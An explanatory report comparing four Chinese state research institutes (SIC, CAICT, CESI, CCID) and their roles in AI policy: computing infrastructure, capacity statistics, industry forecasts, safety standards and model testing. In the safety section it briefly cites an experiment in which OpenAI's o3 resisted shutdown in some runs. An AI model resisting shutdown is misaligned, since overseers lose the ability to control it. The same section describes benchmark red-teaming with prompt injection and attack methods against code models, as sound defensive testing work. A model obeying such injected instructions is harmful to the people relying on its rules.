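# China's State Information Center compared with CAICT, CESI and CCID on AI policy

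## The four institutes and the ministries they serve

Four Chinese state research bodies advise the government on artificial intelligence (AI). Three work for the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT): the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which does research and testing; the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which organises technical standards; and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), an industry research and consulting body. The fourth, the State Information Center (SIC, 国家信息中心), works for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency.

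The institutes' work differs roughly as their parent ministries' work does. SIC forecasts the economy, collects data and runs a computer network that government offices share. The three MIIT bodies focus more on companies and products. None of the four can issue regulations, and none belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and lead author of China's binding AI rules. Any influence they have on the rules must therefore go through the agencies that issue them.

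### Public institutions and their routes to influence

All four are legally public institutions (事业单位). A note to the English version of the NDRC's *National Development and Reform Commission Budget (2017)* defines these as organisations that government departments create and lead to provide services in fields such as education, science and health. They are not government agencies, and their employees are not civil servants. The state fully or partly funds most of them. According to the note, public institutions generate no income, but this fits SIC and CAICT poorly because both have had companies attached to them.

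CAICT has no power to make rules, but its experts contribute to policy and legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the American and British AI safety institutes (AISIs). The same experts publish articles that set out MIIT's view of current issues, which makes the articles useful to companies trying to anticipate the ministry's next step.

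Supplying data is a less visible way to gain some influence over policy, because planning agencies use forecasts to decide how much to build and where. Standards and tests matter later, once a rule exists. Matt Sheehan's guide to the Chinese AI bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), describes how the CAC made companies register their AI models and test them before release. Such a rule has little effect until a technical standard specifies the test, so the specialists who draft the standard decide much of what companies must do.

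Think tanks advise senior leaders in writing. *Whispering Advice, Roaring Praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report for the German research institute MERICS, describes *pishi* (批示), the comments that leaders write on documents. A leader can use a comment to request a study, sometimes with funding attached. The think tank sends up its research, and the leader then marks the points of interest, asks for more or decides on the proposal. Think tanks compete for these comments. Outsiders cannot see them, which is a serious obstacle to measuring a think tank's influence from abroad.

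The party also expects think tanks to explain its policies to the public, and Grünberg and Stec treat this as a duty alongside giving advice. An institute's commentary on a new plan may therefore be part of carrying the plan out, and does not prove that the institute helped write it.

As of May 2024, Grünberg and Stec sorted Chinese think tanks by their distance from the party-state. "Official" think tanks are units inside party or government organisations, led by party secretaries who hold bureaucratic rank. They have the most direct effect on policy and the least freedom in research, though some frank debate may take place in private. "Semi-official" think tanks belong to public organisations such as universities or industry associations, which supervise them more loosely. "Civil" think tanks have no such affiliation and the least direct effect on policy.

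The four institutes fall on the official side of the MERICS typology because ministries host them. Asia Society's *Technology* (2023), a guide to the Chinese institutions in this field, calls CAICT an official think tank. The institutes can be official think tanks while also being public institutions. The typology's standard example of an official think tank, the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet, describes itself as a public institution in *What We Do* (2026). The typology's categories are not clear-cut, since the Chinese Academy of Sciences counts as semi-official despite its affiliation to the State Council. But the typology's main limit here is that it puts all four institutes in the same category, so any difference between SIC and the other three has to lie in the work they do and the ministries they do it for.

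### SIC: forecasts, data and a government network

In 1986 the State Council approved a State Economic Information System, a nationwide network of offices for gathering and analysing economic data. SIC opened on 24 January 1987 to head the system, according to its own description in Devex's *State Information Center of China*. Its parent was then the State Planning Commission. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Humbling of the NDRC*, this Soviet-style planning authority dated from 1952 and was renamed in 1998 and again in 2003, when it became the NDRC.

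The State Information Center (SIC) had 453 staff, 381 of them in technical or professional posts, according to its own early profile from the years when the old commission still existed. One department forecast the economy, using a monthly monitoring system, a quarterly model and another model for the medium and long term. Others built databases, collected prices and designed computer networks. SIC also maintained the Chinese part of an international model of the world economy. The whole system had more than 10,000 staff and included information centres in 30 provinces and regions and some 1,500 counties. Economists and computer engineers worked together at SIC from early on, so its work was never purely economic.

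The engineering side grew in 2010, when SIC also became the administration centre for the national e-government network. The Gansu Economic Research Institute's *2020年电子政务外网运维费项目支出绩效评价报告*, a review of one province's spending on the network's upkeep, says that party committees, people's congresses, governments, political advisory bodies, courts and prosecutors use the network to share information and run common applications across departments and regions. Gansu's information centre began building the provincial part in 2009 and opened it in January 2012, with subsidies from the NDRC and SIC. The network there now connects national, provincial, city and county offices, and in places reaches villages. The Gansu institute and the Gansu information centre are one organisation with two names, which combines economics and network administration as SIC does, but on a smaller scale.

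SIC now names economic forecasting, building government information systems and big data as its specialities. In its Devex entry, it says it assists the party's Central Committee, the State Council, the NDRC and governments at every level, though it has reason to overstate its audience. The US-China Business Council's (2020) organisation chart of the NDRC shows a more modest link, with one vice chairman, Ning Jizhe, as the liaison for SIC. Ning's other duties were policy research, the national economy and foreign investment, so SIC's link to the NDRC's leadership at the time was the official in charge of the general economy. Ning was also the liaison for the Academy of Macroeconomic Research, so SIC was not the NDRC's only source of economic advice.

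Information on SIC's funding is patchy. The early profile lists a subordinate company, China Guoxin Information Corporation. The NDRC listed 19 subsidised public institutions in its 2017 budget, including its macroeconomic institute and a centre for reviewing drug prices, but not SIC. Any public money SIC received that year must have come through another budget.

SIC's best-known former manager is Liu He, an economic adviser to Xi Jinping who became vice premier in 2018. The official biography, Xinhua's *Liu He* (2017), lists him as executive deputy director of SIC from 1998 to 2001 and as president of China Economic Information Network, an online data service. Caixin Global's *Xi Adviser Liu He Named Vice Premier* (2018) and Brookings (2022) give the same years. China Vitae, a database of officials' careers, dates the SIC post to 2003 to 2011, but the earlier dates are more reliable because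 the official biography lists Liu in those later years as deputy director of the office that served the party's leading group on financial and economic affairs. Liu's career is evidence that a post at SIC could once lead to high economic office, but he left more than twenty years before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that senior economic officials now read the center's AI reports.

### The three institutes under the industry ministry

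CAICT began in 1957 as the research academy of the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications. It came under the Ministry of Information Industry in 1998 and under MIIT in 2008, according to a company entry at the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance. Its background in telecommunications led it to do testing, which SIC does not do. CAICT says in its description at GSA, an association of mobile suppliers, that it supports the state's plans and policies for the industry, as well as its standards, testing and certification. New America's *Profile* (2018) called it "more than a brain trust" because of its significant regulatory roles.

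CAICT runs testing as a business as well as a public service. Its testing and certification arm has its own brand, China Telecommunication Technology Labs, which appears in the Car Connectivity Consortium's *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*. A company profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin describes a subsidiary in Baoding that turns CAICT's research into products, with a base for making instruments and centres for testing 5G equipment and connected vehicles. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that CAICT has run third-party AI evaluations since 2018, leads an industry alliance and houses an MIIT evaluation laboratory.

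CESI and CCID have narrower jobs. Asia Society lists industrial standards and the monitoring of industries' performance among MIIT's many duties, and the two institutes match those two duties fairly well. CESI organises the work on technical standards, in which specialists agree on definitions, requirements and methods of measurement that companies can then follow. CCID studies industries and markets and advises on them. Its forecasts make it the most similar of the three to SIC, but an industry ministry wants to know which firms and products are getting ahead, while a planner wants to know what an industry will add to the economy and how much power, land and investment it will need.

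| Body | Parent | Main product | Main policy tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIC | NDRC | Economic forecasts, data, administration of the e-government network | Analysis for planners |
| CAICT | MIIT | Technology research, tests and certificates | Testing, with input to policy and standards |
| CESI | MIIT | Technical standards | Organising the drafting of standards |
| CCID | MIIT | Industry research and consulting | Industry forecasts and advice |

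### Who does what above them

An institute's influence is limited by its parent's, and the parents are responsible for different parts of AI policy. Sheehan describes the CAC as the regulator, the NDRC as the coordinator and MIIT as technical support. The CAC has written and enforced the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI rules, leads on the use of AI in industry, and does much of the technical work behind the regulations through CAICT and the standards bodies.

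The NDRC is a very powerful agency, arguably the strongest of the ministries according to Asia Society, but before 2023 its AI work was mostly building computing infrastructure. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, China's leaders worried about the gap with the United States and asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries, though they never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice chair leads a working group of several ministries, but he cannot confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works.

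The evidence for this important claim is thin, but the public record is consistent with it. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been listed second among the signatories of major AI regulations. It also leads the work on AI Plus, the State Council's 2025 plan to spread AI through the economy. The agency SIC serves has therefore moved from the edge of AI policy to near its centre since 2023, without SIC having to change its own work.

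Asia Society notes that the NDRC's policies often overlap with the mandates of other ministries, and in March 2023 both the NDRC and MIIT took over duties from the Ministry of Science and Technology. CAICT, though an MIIT body, belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Sheehan was told sits under the NDRC. The association began work publicly in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

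The March 2023 reform also created the National Data Administration, a government agency that, like SIC, sits under the NDRC. Its job is to put data to economic use. According to Asia Society, it took over smart cities, digital public services and data-sharing between departments from the CAC, and the national big data strategy, the digital economy and digital infrastructure from the NDRC itself. Many of these areas overlap with SIC's work, since SIC lists big data among its specialities and administers the network over which departments share data. However, the duties that moved were policymaking powers, which SIC, as a public institution, never held. Asia Society names only the CAC and the NDRC as giving up duties, and it is unclear whether any of SIC's staff or projects also moved to the new agency.

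## Computing centres, industry forecasts and the AI Plus plan

In December 2020, more than two years before the National Data Administration existed, SIC's department for informatisation and industry issued a guide for cities that wanted an intelligent computing centre (智算中心), a data centre for training and running AI models. The guide, State Information Center's *智能计算中心规划建设指南* (2020), is a useful test of the label "economic and planning-focused" because it covers hardware as well as finances.

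### SIC's guide for cities

The idea originated outside SIC. In April 2020 the NDRC, SIC's parent, put intelligent computing centres on its official list of "new infrastructure" and planned about ten regional data-centre clusters and intelligent computing centres. In the same month, according to the guide's preface, the server maker Inspur proposed the concept of the intelligent computing centre (智算中心). The NDRC had therefore already decided that China should have such centres, and the guide was meant to help local governments work out what to build and how to pay for it.

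SIC defines an intelligent computing centre as public infrastructure that supplies the computing power, data and algorithms that AI applications need. It distinguishes these centres from supercomputing centres, which government research bodies fund and run for scientists, and from cloud data centres, which sell services to customers. The government pays for an intelligent computing centre and sets its direction, and a company builds and operates it.

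The centre's work has four steps. It produces computing power with AI servers, which combine an ordinary processor with chips that do many calculations in parallel, usually graphics processors (GPUs). It pools the power by connecting servers and storage through fast networks, since training a large model can take more chips than one server holds. It schedules the power with software that divides the pool into standard units and assigns them to users, who don't need to know which chip does their work. Finally, it releases the power by turning it into something a hospital or factory can use, such as a trained model or an online service.

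SIC wants computing to become a basic public service, like water and electricity, so that small firms can use AI without buying their own servers. It argues that governments usually pay for utilities, so they should pay for computing centres too. It also sees a security risk, because a centre connects a city's data and applications, and private or foreign owners could gain a monopoly over them. For the same reason, it wants leading state-controlled companies to build the centres.

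The comparison with utilities is only partly convincing, because a firm can rent computing power from another province, while a city needs its own water pipes. The case for public access to computing therefore seems stronger than the case for a centre in every city.

SIC does not recommend a computing centre for every city. It tells local governments to establish the uses, the market and the expected returns first, to avoid blind investment. It sees the strongest demand in cities that specialise in AI and in medium-sized or larger cities with enough people and economic strength to serve the surrounding area. Places that already have large data centres could convert them. A slide version of the guide (State Information Center, 2020) also lists the drawbacks of each way of funding a centre. Government funding strains budgets and may waste money, while a centre that a company funds and runs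 leaves the government with little control and at risk of being pressured by a big firm.

Inspur hosted the guide on its website and, according to the slides, also researched and published it jointly with SIC's department, with which it shares the copyright. Inspur sells AI servers, which the guide treats as the core of every centre, so the claims about demand, such as the forecast that AI will account for over 80% of all computing needs, are partly a supplier's claims. The warning against blind investment is more credible because it goes against a supplier's interest. It is unclear from the text who wrote which part, so the technical chapters are weak evidence of SIC's own engineering expertise. The guide is better evidence that SIC was willing to put its name to recommendations for public investment, state-controlled builders and a check on demand before construction.

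### Measuring capacity and use

CAICT began by counting. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) put the country's total at 135 EFLOPS in 2020, 55% more than the year before. One EFLOPS is 10^18 calculations per second. CAICT assumed that a server lasts about six years, so its method adds up six years of shipments:

capacity = sum over the last six years of (units shipped that year × average computing power per unit that year)

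CAICT did this separately for ordinary servers and for AI chips, and added supercomputers. It also ranked the provinces, and Beijing, Guangdong and Shanghai led with more than 15 EFLOPS each. A year later, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) gave a total of 202 EFLOPS for 2021 and reported that nearly 20 intelligent computing centres were running and over 20 more were under construction.

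An index like this can show a ministry where computing capacity is growing and how fast, but it counts idle chips the same as those that run all day. CAICT examined use in a later study, *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025). CAICT found that use of AI computing facilities varies widely, and that those led by local governments or state-owned investment platforms in particular need to deliver more value. It also described a tendency to put construction ahead of operation, which it thought was starting to change.

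CAICT proposes matching each centre to a type of work, whereas SIC had sorted cities by population, wealth and industry. Training a model with 100 billion or more parameters (its adjustable numbers) from scratch takes a cluster of some 10,000 chips and at least 1 EFLOPS. A centre a tenth of that size can adapt a smaller model to an industry or run a finished one. CAICT estimates that adapting models makes up 90% of training work, so most cities don't need a giant cluster.

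Even a busy centre uses only part of its nominal capacity, because chips lose time waiting for data from one another. CAICT considers it fairly good if a cluster does 40–50% of the calculations its chips could in theory perform. CAICT's criticism of local centres rests more on its general judgement than on published cases. The examples it names are mostly successes, such as a centre in Ningbo with over 80% of its capacity in use.

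The centres that CAICT criticises are the kind SIC recommended, with local governments as investors, but this does not show that SIC's advice caused their poor use. SIC's guide had no binding force, and the NDRC had already promoted such centres. The guide also told cities to check demand first, so a city that built a centre without customers was ignoring that advice.

The guide may have had more effect on vocabulary. In 2025 CAICT, an institute under another ministry, defined AI computing infrastructure as public infrastructure that provides computing, data and algorithm services for AI applications. SIC and Inspur had published nearly the same wording in 2020, though the two institutes may have drawn on a common source.

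### The national computing network

SIC's guide dealt with scheduling inside one centre. China is now trying to schedule computing across the whole country through a national integrated computing power network. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) explains that the network sends data and tasks to wherever suitable machines are free. Demand is highest in the east, while land and power are cheaper in the west, so an urgent medical task might run nearby, while a large model might be trained a thousand kilometres away. The network builds on "East Data, West Computing", a programme that concentrates data centres in eight hub regions.

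Guo Mingjun, one of the experts in the article, heads SIC's computing economy division. Guo calls centralised development a defining feature of the network and compares the hubs to a national "reservoir" of computing power. The existence of this division suggests that computing is a lasting part of SIC's work, but other bodies are doing the measuring and building. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs the test platform that monitors capacity, and the National Data Administration is responsible for turning it into a full national system. In September 2026, MIIT announced coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

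In June 2026 the Pengcheng platform covered 1,370 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity, about 72% of the national total, which implies a total of about 1,900 EFLOPS. MIIT's count for the end of June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, according to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025).

MIIT's later counts help show whether these two totals are comparable. They appear in China Daily (2026), Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), Sputnik's *截至6月底中国智能算力同比增长177%* (2026) and Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026).

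| End of | AI computing capacity (EFLOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | Gu |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | China Daily |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | Xinhua Daily Telegraph |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | Sputnik |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | Zhou and Zhao |

The total of about 1,900 implied by the Pengcheng figures is very close to MIIT's count for March 2026. MIIT evidently treats its counts as one series, since it reported that the June 2026 figure was 177% higher than a year earlier (788 × 2.77 is about 2,183). Both June figures are in FP16, a 16-bit number format common in AI work. The implied total and the 788 are therefore broadly comparable, and official capacity grew by a factor of about 2.4 between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The 1,370 EFLOPS on the platform is not comparable with the 788 because it covers only the monitored part. CAICT's 135 EFLOPS for 2020 is not comparable either,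 because it includes ordinary servers and supercomputers and uses the more demanding 32-bit format.

Figures for the hubs are harder to reconcile. CAICT, citing the National Data Administration, puts the eight hubs' capacity at 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, of which 80.8%, or about 174 EFLOPS, was AI capacity. According to the People's Daily, the hubs held more than 80% of national AI capacity a year later, which would be over 1,500 EFLOPS. Construction alone is unlikely to explain an almost ninefold rise in one year. The two figures are probably based on different number formats or different boundaries for the hubs.

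MIIT also publishes the *shangjialü* (上架率), the share of rack space that has equipment in it. Xinhua's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) gives a figure of 71.4% for the country's computing facilities in June 2026. The English version, Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), translates the term as "utilization rate", which is easy to misread because a full rack may still do little work. The figure therefore doesn't settle the question CAICT raised about local centres.

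### AI Plus and the NDRC's other advisers

Computing is only one part of the AI Plus plan. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It aims for the penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not specify whether the rate is a share of people, firms or devices, which will make success hard to judge.

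Local governments have nonetheless begun to copy the number. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets the same target of over 90% for 2030 and adds its own target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the city's "intelligent economy".

The State Council assigned the NDRC "overall coordination", which puts in writing part of the role that Sheehan describes. The NDRC presents the plan in economic terms. In an explainer quoted in Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*, it says AI can offer a new way to raise total factor productivity, meaning more output from the same labour and capital. China's workforce is shrinking, so its economy needs such gains to keep growing. SIC's economists have studied this kind of question since the 1980s.

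But the NDRC has other advisers on AI. The day after the plan's release, the People's Daily printed an article on it by the Tsinghua University professor Zhang Yaqin and Huo Fupeng, director of the NDRC's Innovation-Driven Development Center. Zhang and Huo (2025) compare AI Plus with Internet Plus, a state initiative from 2015. They argue that the internet made production more efficient by connecting people and firms, while AI can also apply and create knowledge, so it should change the economy more deeply.

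The article's speed and prominence suggest that Huo's centre was close to the plan. Like other think-tank commentaries, it does not prove that the centre helped draft the plan, but it does show that AI advice within the NDRC need not come from SIC. Guo's comments cover a narrower subject, the computing network, which is also part of AI Plus. The plan calls for improvements to the national network and a better match between supply and demand.

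The NDRC's AI work now goes beyond the domestic economy. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, it and other departments released an action plan for international cooperation. Wei and Yang (2026), in *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》发布*, list its eight actions:

- supply of high-quality data
- wider access to computing power
- sharing of open-source AI
- use of AI across industries
- joint training of skilled workers
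- joint work on rules and standards
- cooperation on safety governance
- AI for good

The plan also covers cross-border data flows and help for developing countries, according to Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026). Three of the eight actions concern rules, safety and ethics, so an institute that serves the NDRC could now receive requests on these subjects too. Wei and Yang attribute the plan to the NDRC and other departments and do not name any research institute, so their account does not show that SIC was involved.

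### Industry reports from CCID and CAICT

CCID and CAICT both serve MIIT, but the general reports on the AI industry that they published in January 2026 differ considerably. CCID Think Tank's *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), published in the trade newspaper China Electronics News, makes five predictions for the coming year, including a larger market, better models and wider use of AI agents. It then describes four problems: Chinese firms have trouble buying advanced chips, models still fail at complex professional tasks, good training data is scarce, and many companies that sell AI applications depend on subsidies or one-off projects. Its recommendations to the government are more research on chips and software, better datasets, more funding and wider use of AI, and an official could turn much of this into a work plan.

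CCID's data are weaker than its advice because it takes most of its numbers from MIIT and commercial research firms. It gives three forecasts of annual growth in China's AI market, ranging from 30.6% to 47.1%, without choosing among them. The market would grow to about 3.8 times its size in five years at the lowest rate and about 6.9 times at the highest. CCID uses an estimate of 1,037.3 EFLOPS for computing capacity in 2025, from the market researcher IDC and Inspur, SIC's partner on the 2020 guide. MIIT's count for the end of that year was about 50% higher.

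CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) is a long technical survey for people in the industry, with chapters on models, applications, open-source software, standards, safety and international cooperation. It covers how well the technology works and where firms are using it, and many of its findings come from CAICT's own tests, whose results buyers and engineers can use directly. For example, CAICT monitored 11 online platforms that offered R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Between February and September 2025, the average share of successful requests rose from 87.01% to 99.36%, and the wait for the first piece of an answer fell from 3.07 seconds to 1.02. CAICT also checked datasets at several large state-owned companies and found missing detail, repetition and material unrelated to the business.

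CAICT's figures also appear in official statements. It estimated that China's core AI industry would pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and that the country had over 6,000 AI companies. MIIT gave both figures at a press conference the same month, China Daily reported. CAICT credits the figure of 788 EFLOPS for mid-2025 to its own index, while the People's Daily credits it to MIIT. Matching numbers do not show who had them first, but CAICT describes the industry estimate as its own calculation, so the ministry probably relied on CAICT. This is more direct influence than a newspaper commentary, because the ministry's figures then circulate as facts about the industry.

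SIC's guide has no comparable forecasts. Although SIC specialises in economic forecasting, it and Inspur took their outlook for AI from others. CCID supplied the estimate that the core AI industry would exceed 160 billion yuan in 2020, and its consulting arm supplied a forecast that the AI chip market would grow from 12.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 30.6 billion in 2021. Estimates of AI's effects on national growth came from the consulting firms McKinsey and Accenture. The guide added advice on which cities should build computing centres, who should own them and how officials should approve them. On this evidence, "planning-focused" describes SIC's early AI work better than "economic" does.

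## AI safety reports, standards and testing

CAICT, CCID and CESI all work on AI safety, but for different readers. CAICT writes mainly for companies that build or use AI, CCID for officials who draft laws, and CESI for engineers who need measurable requirements. SIC's role is harder to establish because official Chinese lists of contributors often end with "and others".

### Describing the risks

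CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）* (2026) is a guide to managing AI risks inside a company. CAICT calls its framework "two horizontals, three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the stages of developing, deploying and using a model.

During development, managers decide what the model is for, which uses are off limits and how much risk the company will accept. Engineers screen the training data, train the model to recognise unsafe answers and then attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming). At deployment, the company checks the software and servers around the model and adds guardrails. These include simple filters for banned words, programs that look for harmful intent behind innocent wording, and limits on what an AI agent may do without permission. Once people are using the model, the company controls access, labels AI-generated content and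 monitors for problems, including users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

Much of this is ordinary security practice applied to AI. CAICT's main contribution is to organize it and add cases, such as the Postal Savings Bank of China, which filters its customer-service chatbot with a list of sensitive words and a small, specially trained model. The previous edition, *人工智能风险治理报告（2024年）* (2024), followed the usual risk-management steps of identifying, assessing and responding to risks. The newer edition is organized by stage, which makes it easier to see which team in a company has to do what.

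CAICT also ran its own tests and found hallucinations (invented or unfounded statements) in more than 10% of the output of language models and more than 30% of the output of models that also handle images or sound. It does not name the models or describe the questions, so the figures show the problem was common but don't help in choosing a product. On loss of control, it relies on foreign research, such as a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

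CCID approaches AI risk by type of harm rather than by product. *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a study by its institute for policy and regulation, sorts ethical risks into five classes and traces each to faults in both technology and rules.

| Class of risk | Examples | Causes, according to CCID |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement of rights | Misuse of personal data, harm to health, breach of copyright | Excessive data collection, consent rules that are hard to apply |
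| Discrimination | Unfair decisions about a group, discriminatory content | Hidden bias in training data, unclear standards for that data |
| Social harm | False information, financial loss, mental harm | Bad training data, weak content checks, no adequate response to job losses |
| Unclear responsibility | Disputes over who is liable, unfair sharing of benefits and duties | Unpredictable decisions, many parties involved in one product |
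| Loss of control | Weaker human skills and judgement, loss of the ability to control AI | Overreliance on algorithms, self-learning systems, ethics reviews that are only a formality |

The classes overlap, since a false medical answer could infringe a patient's rights, cause social harm and leave nobody clearly responsible. The classes can still help lawmakers decide which harms existing law covers. CCID recommends updating current laws, drafting a general AI law when the time is right, and exploring ways to link a company's ethical record to its access to finance and government contracts.

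CCID also interviewed more than ten Chinese companies, including Huawei, Tencent and JD.com. The companies wanted rules that vary with the use and the level of risk, better coordination between rules, and clearer definitions of terms such as "public opinion attributes and social mobilisation capacity", which determines which recommendation algorithms a company must register. These companies already have to comply with the rules, and CCID is well placed to pass their complaints to MIIT.

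CCID's policy institute lists its clients at the end of the study, and the list reveals more about influence than the five classes do. The institute supports AI legislation at the National People's Congress and several departments of MIIT. It has also worked for the NDRC's high-technology department on AI work plans and the development of large models, and for the National Data Administration on data protection. The NDRC, SIC's parent, has therefore received AI advice from an institute under another ministry. The list is partly advertising, and it does not show what the NDRC did with the advice. The institute also sells compliance plans to companies, so it advises firms as well as the officials who write the rules for them.

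In its 2020 computing guide, SIC cited security as a reason for having state-controlled companies build the centres. Neither MIIT institute mentions SIC as a partner in its study of risks. CAICT thanks several universities, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and two state telecoms companies, among others, but its list is open-ended, so it doesn't rule out a contribution from SIC.

### How a standard is made

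A Chinese AI standard usually begins with a request from an industry or a ministry. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) records 187 requests collected in January 2025. Meetings followed in February and March with chip makers, model developers, large state-owned companies and 12 technical committees, the expert groups that manage standards in their fields.

One of several standards committees then takes up the proposal. TC28, the national committee for information technology, has had a subcommittee on AI since March 2020 and handles the trustworthiness and management of AI systems. TC260, the cybersecurity committee that works under the CAC's direction, handles the security of generative AI and the labelling of its output. MIIT also has its own AI standards committee.

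If the national standards administration accepts the proposal, it adds the project to its plan under a number such as 20252038-Z-469, where 2025 is the year and Z marks a technical guidance document. A T marks an ordinary recommended standard. Companies, institutes and other bodies write a draft, invite comments and revise it. After experts review the text, the administration approves it and issues a recommended standard under a GB/T number. The standard is legally voluntary, but it can become hard to avoid if a regulator uses it to judge compliance with a binding rule.

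CESI is active from the first requests to the tests that follow publication. In July 2025 it listed 21 national standards on AI safety and governance, at very different stages:

- three published standards, on generative AI services, the labelling of training data by annotators, and data for training and fine-tuning
- four planned standards with project numbers, including one on assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks
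- three technical guidance documents, including one on AI applications used by minors
- eleven proposals, on subjects such as AI agents, robots, guardrails and the detection of AI-generated content

Fourteen of the 21 have titles that begin with "Cybersecurity Technology", and their subjects are close to TC260's field. CESI's list shows that an MIIT institute closely follows the CAC's side of AI standards, although the list covers national work and does not prove that CESI drafted every item. The connection is not new. *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a Chinese text that an information security standards group wrote and CESI published on its website.

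In January 2026, TC260's secretariat released for comment *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft practice guide to the safe use of AI. Practice guides are less formal than national standards. The list of drafting organisations begins with CESI, followed by research and data bodies under the regulators of broadcasting, transport, health, education and emergency management, then two state banks, several laboratories and security centres, a technical centre of the CAC, and companies including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi.

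The 22 organisations named include information centres that run data systems for the health and education ministries, among others, much as SIC does for the NDRC. Such centres evidently have a place in AI security work. SIC is not named, and neither are CAICT and CCID, but the list ends with "and others", so SIC's absence is weak evidence that it was not involved. CESI is named first, which suggests that it led the drafting, because Chinese drafting lists normally put the leading organisation first.

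CESI also represents China in the main international committee for AI standards, where its experts serve as convenor and secretary of a working group on computational methods. China leads 9 of the committee's 81 standards, according to CESI, compared with 31 for the European Union, so China's influence there is still modest.

### Tests and company promises

CAICT does much of its testing through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry group for which it acts as secretariat. It launched the AI Safety Benchmark with more than 30 organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items on prohibited content, data security and social ethics. Testers use more than 20 attack methods, including prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into a model's input to override its rules.

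To test models that write code, for example, CAICT builds risky requests from fragments of real open-source code, then applies 13 attack methods to produce malicious instructions. The test set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the whole benchmark around content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks (the dangers that come with the most capable models).

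CAICT acknowledges that the industry has no agreed method for testing safety and that results from different testers are hard to compare. Its 2026 report gives no benchmark scores for named models, so buyers cannot use it to find out which models did well.

CESI has a rival benchmark, LMBench. Its security part covers legal compliance, privacy and "value alignment", which in China includes conformity with official values. By July 2025 CESI had evaluated models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile, and drawn up a whitelist for state-owned enterprises. It was also helping Sinopec, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid choose models to build their own systems on. A place on the whitelist could bring a developer large contracts, so developers have a commercial reason to take the test even where no law requires it.

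CAICT's other tool is the voluntary promise. In December 2024 AIIA issued a set of AI safety commitments, which CAICT had drafted. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. By January 2026 there were 22. They promised to:

- set up teams responsible for safety and risk management
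- test models rigorously
- protect training data and users' data
- secure the infrastructure on which models run
- be more open about their models and safety measures
- do research on frontier safety

CAICT released a revised version of the AI safety commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and others. The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), launched by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), adds a seventh commitment on international cooperation and a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk fields.

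The commitments leave companies considerable freedom. Companies must test models with red teams before releasing or updating them, but they set their own "realistic" limits for risk. No commitment specifies a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, and companies face no penalty for breaking a commitment.

Outside checks are limited too. In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of their safety work on an AIIA website, including descriptions of their safety teams, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. These examples make it easier to notice a company that has no safety work to report, but they are self-reported. CAICT suggests verifying such disclosures through sandbox trials (tests in a controlled setting) and cooperation with third parties, but in January 2026 it still treated these as future steps.

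The NDRC speaker at the Shanghai meeting where CAICT released the new version was Huo Fupeng of the Innovation-Driven Development Center, which was prominent in explaining AI Plus. SIC may have contributed behind the scenes, but this is another case in which a different NDRC centre publicly represented the agency's AI work.

### The CAC's safety framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, with guidance from the CAC. The framework is not binding, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats it as an early sign of the standards, and possibly the regulations, that may follow. Four months after the first version, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

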